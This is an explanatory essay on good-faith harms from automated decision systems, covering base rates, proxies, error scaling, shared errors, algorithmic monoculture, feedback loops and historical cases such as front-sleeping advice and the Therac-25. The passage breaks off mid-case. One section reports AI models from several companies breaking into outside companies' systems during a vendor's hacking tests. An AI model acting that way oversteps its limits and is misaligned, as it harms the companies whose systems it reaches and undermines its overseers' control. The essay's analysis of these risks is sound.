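# Good-faith harms from automated decision systems: how well-meant decisions turn into large-scale error

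## What is a good-faith harm, and how does it differ from misuse?

Governments, hospitals, banks and schools use automated decision systems to make decisions about people, or to guide the officials and professionals who make them. The systems help decide who receives a benefit, which patient a nurse sees first and whose loan a bank approves. Some have caused good-faith harm, meaning that they harmed a great many people even though those who built, ordered or ran them meant to help, or at least to do their duty.

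Suppose a benefits agency makes claimants send in their pay slips every month. Some lose slips, miss the deadline and go without money, so the agency writes a program that takes earnings straight from employers' payroll records and stops the benefit in any month when earnings exceed the limit. The program counts all the pay a claimant receives in a calendar month. But some employers pay every four weeks, which makes thirteen paydays a year, so in one month their staff appear to have earned double and the program stops their benefit. Nobody at the agency wanted this; they wrote the program to spare claimants paperwork.

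### The systems and their errors

An automated decision system is a rule set, statistical model or language model that makes decisions about people or recommends them to an official or professional. The definition includes recommendations because a human very often signs off on the result. A legal paper, *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025), gives the example of a bank employee who decides on a loan after an algorithm has assessed the customer's creditworthiness, and notes that many risks of discrimination are similar whether or not a person makes the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also covers systems that only write a summary for the officer who decides, but it exempts programs that apply a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. That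 exemption is sensible but hard to apply. The programmers in the invented case would probably have called their program a calculation, but they made a judgment, and a bad one, when they counted income by payday.

"AI" would be too narrow a term for these systems. Australian agencies consistently leave rules-based systems out of what they report as AI, according to *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (2026), so a program like the payday check would not appear in their statements. Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, reserve "automated decision systems" for predictions drawn from patterns in past data. A claimant loses the same money whether the error comes from a fixed rule or a prediction, which is a good reason to define the term broadly enough to include both.

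*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems into five classes. Three broader kinds are enough to understand most cases: fixed rules, statistical prediction and language models.

Florida's ACCESS and Texas's TIERS process eligibility for public benefits using fixed rules that people wrote. Their failures typically occurred because programmers had coded rules incorrectly or because the software distorted the policy it was meant to implement.

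With statistical prediction, a computer derives the rule from past cases, as with credit scores. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, for example, uses a model fitted to old child-welfare records to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Experts can read that model's weights to see what raises a score, which they can't usefully do with a deep neural network.

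Language models generate text, and an outside company has usually trained them on general material rather than for the task at hand. One common use is summarising long files for caseworkers. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public AI register, found that Canadian departments already have chatbots and summarisers built on such models. These tools leave the decision to officers but shape the information officers receive. If a summary omits a claimant's hospital stay, the claim could be wrongly denied, just as it could be under a faulty rule. Language models can also produce fluent text that is false. New York City launched its MyCity chatbot to help business owners with regulations, but the chatbot generated answers saying that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, which is illegal.

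All three kinds make mistakes, and Joanna Redden points out in *The Harm That Data Do* (Scientific American) that some error is inevitable. A false positive is a case the system flags even though the condition it looks for is absent, such as an honest claimant marked as ineligible. A false negative is a case the system passes even though the condition is present. How many of the flagged people are innocent depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases that have the condition.

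A hypothetical example shows how strongly the base rate, here the share of claimants who are ineligible, affects the proportion of flags that are wrong. Suppose 100,000 people claim a benefit and 1% of them, 1,000 people, are ineligible. A check that catches 90% of the ineligible and wrongly flags 2% of the eligible would flag 900 people correctly and 1,980 wrongly. It would be right about nearly 98% of all claimants, yet more than two-thirds of the people it flagged would be eligible. If 10% of claimants were ineligible, the same check would flag 9,000 people correctly and 1,800 wrongly, so one in six of those flagged would be eligible. An agency that hears "98% accurate" and does not ask about the base rate can therefore sincerely but wrongly believe that most of the people flagged are ineligible.

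A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. In the invented case, money received in a calendar month stands in for what a person has to live on. Raji and colleagues discuss a subtler proxy, the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that American homelessness services use to decide who comes first. It assesses how likely a person is to return to homelessness within two years without further housing support. It doesn't assess how much that support would help them, which a service may want to know.

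### Three conditions of good faith

A harm counts as a good-faith harm when the people responsible for it pursue a legitimate aim, sincerely believe that the system serves that aim, and are ready to investigate contrary evidence and to correct or stop the system if the evidence holds up. This is a working definition, and a court or a moral philosopher might well draw the lines elsewhere.

The conditions apply to particular people at particular times. A designer may be sincere while the manager above her has doubts, and people who start in good faith can lose it. In Arkansas, for example, the Department of Human Services replaced nurses' judgment about home-care hours with an algorithm. Officials defended the change as fair and objective, and some of them presumably believed it. Seven people with severe disabilities sued, six of whom had lost more than 30% of their weekly hours. Redden reports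 that when a judge ordered the department in May 2018 to stop using the algorithm, it refused, and the judge found it in contempt. Even if the department launched the algorithm in good faith, its refusal is hard to reconcile with readiness to respond.

Readiness is also the hardest condition for outsiders to check in advance, because it is only a disposition until contrary evidence arrives. Sincere belief is almost as hard to check, since the main witnesses to it are people with every reason to claim it. A better guide is conduct, such as whether anyone tried the system on real cases before the launch and whether anyone read the complaints.

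Variations on the payday program separate good-faith harm from its neighbours:

- A manager uses the program to cut off claimants who have criticised the agency. This is misuse, because the aim itself is illegitimate.
- The team never runs the program on a sample of real payrolls, which would have taken an afternoon. This is negligence, a failure to take the care that the job required.
- The call centre reports that workers on four-week pay keep losing their benefit, and the manager tells staff to stop putting such things in writing. This is wilful blindness: he suspects the truth and arranges not to learn it.

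Misuse and wilful blindness rule out good faith, but negligence does not. Good faith depends on what people wanted and believed, and a team that took too little care may still have been entirely sincere. Calling a harm "good-faith" therefore does not clear the people who caused it of blame. Ignorance can itself be blameworthy, and philosophers call this culpable ignorance.

### Helping people and protecting money

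It is easiest to believe that a harm was done in good faith when the system exists to help the person it assesses, because it is hard to see who would want such a system to fail. Hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff of patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Raji and colleagues, the model had a reported score of over 0.80 on a standard measure of how well it ranks sick patients above healthy ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When outside researchers tested it, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and flagged so many patients without sepsis that staff grew tired of the alerts.

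A current Australian example is the Integrated Assessment Tool, which sets the level of home care for older people. The Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research organisation, says the tool regularly underrates people's needs and that the human assessors may not correct a wrong result, according to Tin Tức's Vietnamese news report *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*.

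Other systems look for overpayments or fraud to protect public money, which is also a legitimate aim. But the agency gains, at least on its books, each time the system flags someone. Believing the system is accurate therefore suits the agency, and outsiders have more reason to doubt that belief. Australia's Robodebt scheme is one disputed case. In 2026, Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* was still attacking the anti-corruption commission's lenient reading of officials' conduct.

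A system meant to help people does much of its damage through false negatives, such as missing a patient with sepsis, while one meant to protect money does its damage mainly through false positives, such as demanding repayment from an honest person. Many systems serve both purposes. A formula that allots home-care hours provides care and also limits spending, and officials can sincerely describe it as a way to help people while their superiors value it for controlling the budget.

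### Merton's five sources of unanticipated consequences

*The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), by the American sociologist Robert Merton, is the classic account of how purposeful action goes wrong. Merton was writing about social action in general, but each of the five causes he named has a clear counterpart in automated decision systems.

The first cause of good-faith harm is ignorance, because people have to act before they know enough. A school district can buy a model that correctly identifies students likely to drop out, while nobody knows whether extra counselling will keep them in school. Raji and colleagues report that some sites have seen significant gains in graduation, while others have seen weak or no effects.

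Error means misreading the situation, and Merton stressed one common form, the assumption that what worked before will work again. Amazon, for example, trained a résumé-screening system on ten years of applications. Rystrøm and colleagues recount that the system penalised applications that referred to women's colleges or women's sports, and that the company scrapped it.

Merton used "immediate interest" to mean that people want the intended result so much that they do not consider any others. The VI-SPDAT spread after a federal mandate required local homelessness services to adopt a formal way to set priorities. The services needed a ranking, and they adopted a tool that had never been widely validated because the resources were lacking.

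In the case of basic values, people do what a value demands without considering the consequences. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic, whose emphasis on hard work and thrift produced wealth that later weakened the ethic. A modern counterpart would be an official who believes fairness means using the same formula for everyone, and so applies it to severely disabled people whose needs it does not capture.

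The last source is the self-defeating prediction, a forecast that changes the situation it describes. Merton cited Marx's prediction that workers would grow more miserable, which helped spur the labour organising that worked against it. A dropout warning may likewise prove false because it gets the student a counsellor. If the school keeps using a model fitted to data from before the counselling began, its predictions can overstate the present risk. Researchers call these "zombie predictions".

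A person who acts from ignorance or error can still meet all three conditions of good faith. Immediate interest is less clearly compatible with them, because someone who badly wants a result may not want to hear about its downsides. A person who acts from basic values may have a legitimate aim and a sincere belief but fail the condition of readiness, because they regard contrary evidence as irrelevant.

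Merton's list also leaves out harms that designers foresee, because his subject was unforeseen consequences. Designers often know that their system will produce false positives. A team might know that its check will wrongly flag 2% of eligible claimants and launch it anyway because it expects the benefits to outweigh the harm. The team anticipates the harm but does not intend it. It can still be acting in good faith, though that depends a good deal on what it arranges for the claimants it wrongly flags.

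### Accident, misuse and structure

By the late 2010s, most writers on AI risk divided the risks into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this left a gap. In their terms, misuse means that people use AI unethically, most clearly when they act from malice. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. They added a third perspective, structure, which covers the incentives and pressures that surround a technology and can push even well-intentioned and competent people into risky choices.

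Each perspective suggests a different remedy. Someone who sees misuse will try to change a malicious person's motives or access, while someone who sees an accident will want a more careful or more competent engineer. Someone who takes the structural view suspects that replacing any one person would leave the risk about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare the problem to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

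Good-faith harm falls outside the clear cases of misuse and overlaps with both accident and structure. It doesn't fit neatly under "accident", because the payday program did exactly what it was written to do, even though the result was unintended. Many harms from fixed rules are similar, and they resemble Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example of structure, the European railways of 1914. On one prominent but contested reading, interlocking timetables forced fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so helped to widen a war, though the trains ran as intended.

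Harms often involve both good faith and misuse. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Commentators at first blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cuts to their unit. It is arguable whether they acted in good faith, since they knew they were giving up some safety, but it is much clearer that the pressure influenced their choice.

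*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a later Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-wrote, distinguishes four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment (the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend), mistakes (it causes harm without knowing) and structural risks. The paper acknowledges that these areas overlap and do not cover everything. Most good-faith harms like the payday case would count as mistakes, structural risks or a mixture, and the paper sets both categories aside. It leaves out mistakes on the grounds that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, already makes them very unlikely to cause severe harm, by which it means harm on the scale of humanity. This is no reassurance about a benefits agency, which can do a great deal of damage far below that threshold and may not have done the testing.

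Neither scheme has an obvious place for negligence. In the discussion under the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter put negligent but unintended harm somewhere between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, the first author of the DeepMind paper, objected to the idea that calling a harm an accident excuses the company that released the product. He pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. By that usage, the payday program's failure is also an accident, and the agency still has to explain why nobody tested the program on a real payroll.

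## How does one mistake reach thousands of people?

The payday program began with a single mistake, the decision to count income by calendar month. To estimate how much damage such a mistake does, multiply four quantities:

total harm = decisions per week × error rate × weeks until correction × harm per wrong decision

The number of weeks until correction, or the detection delay, runs from the first wrong decision until someone stops or corrects the system. Suppose the program makes 50,000 decisions a week and gets 2% of them wrong, the agency takes 30 weeks to correct the program, and each wrong decision costs a claimant $400. That makes 1,000 wrong decisions a week and 30,000 in all, costing claimants $12 million. The table changes one factor at a time.

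| Change | Wrong decisions | Total harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30,000 | $12 million |
| The error rate is 1% instead of 2% | 15,000 | $6 million |
| The agency fixes the program after 3 weeks instead of 30 | 3,000 | $1.2 million |
| The agency repays people quickly, so each error costs $100 | 30,000 | $3 million |
| The program makes 5,000 decisions a week instead of 50,000 | 3,000 | $1.2 million |

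Because error rate, volume and delay multiply, halving any one of them halves the harm, but some are much easier to change than others. Getting the error rate from 2% down to 0.2% could take years of work on unusual cases, while cutting the delay from 30 weeks to three might only require someone to read the complaints. Volume is easiest to limit at the start, through a staged rollout in which an agency expands a system in capped steps and takes each step only if the last one went well.

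The formula is crude because harm per wrong decision rarely stays constant. A claimant may borrow from a friend after one missed payment but lose their flat after three. The formula also ignores how many people the wrong decisions affect. A program that wrongs the same 1,000 claimants every week for 30 weeks gets the same total as one that wrongs 30,000 people once, though the first is probably much worse for the people affected.

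### Cheap checks on everyone

Once an agency has automated a check, running it again costs almost nothing, so the agency can check far more cases. Suppose officials used to check 2,000 claims a week by hand and got 5% wrong, or 100 a week. A program that checks 50,000 a week and gets 2% wrong makes 1,000 wrong decisions, so it harms ten times as many people even though its error rate is less than half that of the officials.

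Checking more people can also change who gets checked. Suppose an agency has 1,000,000 claimants, of whom 1% are ineligible. Its officials used to check only the 20,000 whose claims looked suspicious, of whom 10% were ineligible. They used the check from the earlier base-rate example, which catches 90% of ineligible people and wrongly flags 2% of eligible ones, so they flagged 1,800 people correctly and 360 wrongly. Pleased with these results, the agency writes a program that applies the same check to everyone. The program flags 9,000 of the 10,000 ineligible claimants and 19,800 of the 990,000 eligible ones.

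Most flags are now wrong because extending the check to everyone lowered the base rate from 10% to 1%. With these figures, most flags are correct only when the base rate is above about 2.2%. A pilot on suspicious claims is therefore a poor guide to the results of checking everybody. In one large check, HMRC, the British tax authority, stopped child benefit for many families who were still entitled to it.

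### A hundred officials or one rule

A program is dangerous because it repeats its mistake in every case, while human mistakes are scattered. But it's easy to draw the wrong conclusion from this.

Suppose 100 officials each assess, by hand, 500 claims affected by a new instruction about four-weekly pay, and each official has a 2% chance of misunderstanding it. On average, two officials misunderstand the instruction and 1,000 of the 50,000 claims go wrong. Now suppose one programmer, with the same 2% chance of misunderstanding, writes a rule for all 50,000 claims. The average is still 1,000, but there is a 2% chance that every claim goes wrong and a 98% chance that none does. The programmer's misunderstanding would be a shared error, a mistake repeated across many decisions because they depend on the same rule, model, data or supplier. Sharing an error in this way makes mistakes cluster without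 raising the expected number.

Statisticians measure this clustering with the variance, which describes how widely results scatter around their average. For N decision-makers, the variance of their average error is

σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/N]

Here σ² is the variance of one decision-maker's error, and ρ is the correlation between any two decision-makers' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if everyone makes the same ones. The formula comes from adding N variances of σ² and N(N−1) pairwise covariances of ρσ², then dividing by N².

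In the example, an official's error is 1 if they misunderstand the instruction and 0 if they don't, so σ² is 0.02 × 0.98, or 0.0196. The average error is the share of officials who misunderstand.

- If the officials err independently, the variance is 0.0196/100, or 0.000196. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 1.4 percentage points, which is 700 claims.
- If they fully share the error, the variance stays at 0.0196. The standard deviation is 14 percentage points, or 7,000 claims.

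Real officials make partly shared errors because they attend the same training and read the same guidance. With a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation is about 3,900 claims. Spreading the same claims over 1,000 officials would reduce it only to about 3,800, because a larger N shrinks the second term in the brackets but does not change ρ. The fair comparison is therefore between partly shared and fully shared errors, and that gap is smaller than the one between independent and fully shared errors.

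Whether mistakes are clustered can matter even if the expected number is the same. An appeals office that could easily handle 1,000 wrong decisions would struggle to cope with 50,000 at once.

A claimant wrongly refused by one official may succeed with another, but a shared rule gives the same answer every time. However, 50,000 people with the same complaint are easier to notice than scattered cases, so the error can be found sooner if someone is paying attention to complaints. One correction to the program then helps all of them.

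### The same mistake in different institutions

Someone wrongly refused by one bank can usually try another, but that helps less if both banks use the same system. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The analogy is with farming, where a single pathogen can destroy fields planted with one crop.

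Kleinberg and Raghavan show that monoculture can do harm even in normal conditions, whereas the farming analogy suggests it is dangerous only when something unexpected happens. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluators or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

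If both firms use the algorithm, the one that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If it had ranked the candidates itself, its first choice would often have been someone other than the algorithm's first choice, and so still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee filling two posts. The committee can hire the top two names on one list, or meet again the next day and make a new list for the second post. Under a condition that holds in some standard ranking models, the new list gives a better second hire on average, even though it is no more accurate than the old one.

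"Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare" proves that two competing firms can each have good reason to use the same hiring algorithm, even though both would hire better people on average if neither used it. However accurate the human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm for which this happens. Each firm gains by adopting it, whatever its rival does, but also takes better candidates away from its rival. The proof assumes that a firm hiring second does better with a fresh, equally accurate ranking of the candidates than with the ranking its rival used, and that it does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate.

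This result holds only at some levels of accuracy. If the algorithm were accurate enough, both firms would be better off using it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in that market, but it leaves open whether the same is true in other models. The two-firm result also depends on the firms competing for the same candidates, so it doesn't apply to a benefits agency, which has no rival.

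A person wrongly refused by one decision-maker can be more likely to be wrongly refused by others. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) studies systemic failure, in which every decision-maker fails the same person. It compares the observed rate of systemic failure with the rate expected if failures were independent, by dividing the first by the second. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants. If their errors were independent, 0.1% of good applicants would be refused by all three. If the actual figure is 2%, the ratio is 20.

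To test whether sharing data raises this ratio, Bommasani and colleagues trained models on German credit records and American census data. Models for different tasks learned either from the same people's records or from separate samples of the same population. Sharing records generally, but not always, led to more systemic failure. Average error rates were nearly identical either way, so anyone who looked only at accuracy would have missed the difference. A check by racial group would also have missed much of it, because the failures clustered on individuals far more than on groups.

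The researchers found mixed results for foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that others adapt to particular tasks. With images, models trained from scratch failed the same people more often than models adapted from a shared foundation model, the opposite of what they had predicted. The researchers suspect that the foundation model's much broader training data kept the adapted models from picking up quirks of the small dataset. Sharing a good component can evidently reduce shared errors as well as cause them.

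An agency that buys a second leading model from a different supplier to check the first may get a less independent check than it expects. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

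Some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others, an effect that Kim and colleagues acknowledge their measure cannot separate out. The rate of agreement also depends on which questions are counted. Suppose at least one of two models is wrong on 100 questions, both are wrong on 10 of those, and they give the same wrong answer on 8. Their agreement is 80% of the questions both got wrong, but 8% of all 100. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses the wider count, which is closer to what matters to someone seeking a second opinion. Kim and colleagues also tried a measure that includes questions only one model got wrong, and report similar results.

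There is less evidence on newer models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got six of them wrong, and the wrong answers that GPT-4.1 and Claude shared tended to be given with high confidence. With so few questions, not every comparison was statistically significant, and the paper calls this part exploratory.

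Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real résumés, in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of its ranking. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though some of them were presumably candidates any sensible firm would turn down.

The results were different when each firm had one job to fill and each applicant could accept only one. If all the firms used the same model, the applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. Firms did best with the latest models, which were more accurate than a random mix but also more alike. So monoculture has advantages in a market where a job refused to one applicant goes to another. These advantages matter little to benefit claimants,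 because refusing one eligible person doesn't usually mean that another gets more money.

### One supplier, four AI companies

A shared supplier can spread a mistake even when its customers use different models. AI companies hire Irregular, an Israeli security firm, to test their models' hacking abilities so they can find dangers before release. In August 2026, Meta announced that one of its models had entered another company's systems during such a test (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*). In September, Google said its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems (Reuters, *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure at his firm (Bloomberg, *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks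 Blames 'Error'*).

Irregular has confirmed that all four companies' cases were part of the same issue. Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that four companies independently losing control of their models would be strong evidence about the models, but one badly configured test is mostly evidence about the supplier. I think Constantin is right to count one failure rather than four, but the setup error explains only how the models could reach real companies.

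It doesn't fully explain what they did once they got there, and Google's own head of security engineering said the events showed how important it is to train models to act responsibly.

The shared cause was also slow to come out. Gemini's intrusions happened in May, Irregular notified the developers in late July, and Google's case became public on 18 September. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that on 7 August, when three companies' incidents were already known, Irregular declined to say whether other clients had been affected. As the supplier, Irregular was the only company in a position to see all of its customers' incidents.

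### When a system's outputs become its data

A mistake can also outlast the program that made it. Suppose the payday program records everyone whose benefit it stops as "ineligible", and the agency later uses those records to train a model to predict which claimants are ineligible. The model will learn to link four-weekly pay with ineligibility. The agency could fix the original program and still flag the same people, because the old mistake is now in the training data. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs become its later data.

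Feedback loops can also preserve a false pattern without any wrong decisions. Imagine two districts with the same number of claimants, 1% of whom are ineligible in each. By chance, past records show 60 ineligible claimants in the northern district and 40 in the southern one. The agency divides 1,000 investigations in the same proportion, 600 in the north and 400 in the south. If 1% of the claimants investigated are found ineligible, investigators find six in the north and four in the south. The new records show the same 60:40 split, so the agency concludes that its model was right.

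All ten findings are correct. The mistake is to treat the number of cases found as the number that exist, when the number found depends on where investigators looked. If the agency made all 1,000 visits in the north, the district with more recorded cases, it would find ten cases there and none in the south, and the false difference would grow. Comparing the share of investigations that find a case, which is 1% in both districts, would expose the problem, as would investigating some claimants at random.

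### When one team is enough

Letting many teams judge for themselves is also risky, even when the aim is to avoid shared errors. Suppose five hospitals hold copies of the same patient records, with the names removed. Each is considering publishing them so that researchers can build better diagnostic models. The hospitals don't know that outsiders could identify the patients and that publication would do more harm than good. Each hospital investigates honestly and has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that publication is safe.

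Suppose five teams hold the same records, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish them. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five get it right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 41%. One is enough, because nobody can take the records back. With N teams that each have a probability p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

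No team in the model is selfish or biased. Each team's estimate of a project's value is the true value plus a random error, which is as likely to be too low as too high. But the most optimistic team determines whether the project goes ahead, and the more teams there are, the more its estimate tends to exceed the true value. The same arithmetic applies when any one team can block a project, so giving each of five careful reviewers a veto makes it more likely that a good one is rejected.

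Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should hold back, for example by accepting a majority vote. They concede that history does not clearly support them, since much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, and whose colleagues would probably have voted against the leak. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that the curse may have helped in the past by offsetting excessive deference to authority.

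The 41% figure also depends on the hospitals' errors being independent, which they probably aren't. Hospitals read the same research and may hire the same consultants. If all five relied on one consultant's report, the chance that at least one published would be only 10%, but if one published, all five would. If they relied on the same report half the time and judged independently the other half, the chance that at least one published would be about 25%.

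If five hospitals each have a 1 in 10 chance of making a mistake, the expected number that make it is 0.5, whether they judge independently or share one judgment. Whether sharing is better depends on the kind of harm. If the mistake is publishing patient records, the first publication does nearly all the damage, and sharing a judgment lowers the risk that any hospital publishes them. If the mistake is adopting a faulty screening tool that harms each hospital's own patients, the damage grows with every hospital that adopts it. The chance that all five adopt it is 1 in 100,000 if they err independently and 1 in 10 if they share the error.

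Shared errors also weaken majority voting as a remedy. If each of the five hospitals is wrong 10% of the time, their majority vote is wrong less than 1% of the time when they judge independently, but 10% of the time when they all rely on the same report.

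## Did earlier technologies magnify small errors in the same way?

Small, well-meant mistakes reached thousands of people long before automated decision systems existed. In the five cases below, the mistake spread through childcare manuals, a radiation machine, a missile battery, a spreadsheet and a hospital's drug-ordering software. As in the formula for total harm, most of the harm came from repetition and detection delay. The amount of harm is still disputed for the spreadsheet and the drug-ordering software.

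### Childcare manuals and front sleeping

In the 1955 edition of *Baby and Child Care*, the American paediatrician Benjamin Spock advised parents to put babies to sleep on their backs. In the 1956 edition he recommended putting them on their stomachs. He later explained that a baby lying on its back was more likely to choke on vomit, and might flatten its head by always turning it to the same side. He was trying to protect babies, but sleeping on the stomach greatly raises the risk of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the sudden, unexplained death of a baby.

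*Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) covers 83 books and pamphlets on infant care available in Britain between 1940 and 2002. One recommended front sleeping in 1943, as did a substantial proportion of those from 1954 to 1988. Many authors repeated Spock's arguments, so a parent who looked for a second opinion could easily find the same untested reasoning in another book.

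Some people had already suspected that front sleeping was dangerous. In 1944 a New York pathologist named Abramson noted that two-thirds of babies thought to have suffocated were lying face down, and a campaign against front sleeping followed. A year later a paediatrician named Woolley covered babies' faces with layers of blankets and found that the oxygen in the air they breathed fell only under a rubber sheet. He rejected the suffocation theory, partly because it made bereaved parents feel guilty, and this helped to end the campaign. Its advice was right, although the reason given for it may have been wrong.

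To find out when the evidence became sufficient, Gilbert and colleagues combined the studies in order of publication. The two studies available by 1970 gave a combined odds ratio for SIDS of 2.93 for babies sleeping on their front compared with their back. Because SIDS is rare, that means roughly three times the risk. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.15 to 7.47, so the true increase could have been slight or very large. Even so, Gilbert and colleagues argue that a systematic review in 1970 would have exposed the danger years earlier and might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in the UK. They add that such a review should have led researchers to publish further studies sooner, even if experts had found the evidence too weak to change their advice.

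Nobody published a study of babies' sleeping position between 1970 and 1986, although several researchers were collecting data. One American researcher found that 85% of the babies who had died of SIDS in a large study were on their fronts, and claimed that the proportion was similar among babies in general. He reported no figures for living babies, so there was no way to tell from the 85% whether sleeping on the front was dangerous or safe.

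The harm was also very hard for any one doctor to see. Gilbert and colleagues estimate that England and Wales had 11,000 excess deaths between 1974 and 1991. With very roughly 650,000 births a year, that is about one extra death per thousand babies. A family doctor who looked after 30 newborns a year would see one such death in about 33 years, and could not tell it from the SIDS deaths that would have happened anyway.

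Even large studies understated the risk, because of what Gilbert and colleagues call the "healthy adopter" effect. Families who follow health advice tend to be at lower risk already. While experts recommended front sleeping, these families adopted it and made it look safer than it was. Studies published before the advice changed gave a combined odds ratio of 2.95, while later ones gave 6.91. An agency that evaluates a voluntary programme by studying the people who signed up could be misled in the same way.

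The British government launched its "Back to Sleep" campaign in November 1991, 21 years after the second study. SIDS fell by 50–70% in many countries as front sleeping declined, which is the strongest evidence that front sleeping had been killing babies. The figure of 11,000 assumes the death rate would otherwise have stayed at 0.6 per 1,000 births, its level in the year after the campaign. Gilbert and colleagues call this estimate crude, and it attributes the whole fall to the change in advice. They put the excess deaths in the United States, the rest of Europe and Australasia at 50,000 or more. Even if the true numbers were half as large, this would be by far the deadliest of the five cases.

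Despite the new advice, one-fifth of American mothers still put their babies to sleep in positions other than on the back, according to a finding cited in *Nonsupine Sleep Position Among US Infants* (Ding, Peng and colleagues, 2024).

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987, some of whom died. Hospitals in the United States and Canada had only 11 of the machines.

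The machine had two modes. For electron treatment, it sent a weak beam, spread out by magnets, directly at the patient. For X-ray treatment, it fired a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target, which turned the electrons into X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. The danger was that the strong beam would fire without the target in its path.

Several of the machine's programs ran at the same time, and some of the overdoses came from a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. It worked like this:

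1. The operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, and the software began to set up the machine for the strong beam. Setting the magnets took about eight seconds.
2. The operator noticed the mistake, moved the cursor back up and typed "e" for electrons.
3. If the operator finished within the eight seconds, one part of the software missed the correction. The screen showed electron treatment and the turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam kept its X-ray strength.

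The fault appeared only when an operator typed quickly, which took experience with the machine, so the manufacturer had trouble reproducing it. A physicist and an operator at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, reproduced it in 1986 by practising until they could make the correction fast enough.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, contained the same software error, but it also had hardware interlocks, physical devices that stop the beam if the settings don't match. On that machine the error blew fuses but hurt nobody. The manufacturer left the interlocks out of the Therac-25 because it trusted the software to provide the same protection, and without them the error led to the accidents.

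The overdoses happened at four hospitals:

- Marietta, Georgia, in June 1985
- Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985
- Yakima, Washington, in December 1985 and January 1987
- Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986

After the Hamilton accident, the manufacturer suspected a faulty switch and modified the machines. The Yakima machine already had this modification when a woman treated there in December developed a striped reddening of the skin on her hip. Staff went on treating her, and Leveson and Turner report that nobody acknowledged a malfunction until later accidents were understood. The second Yakima overdose came from a different error. A counter that could hold only 256 values returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the zero caused the software to skip a safety check.

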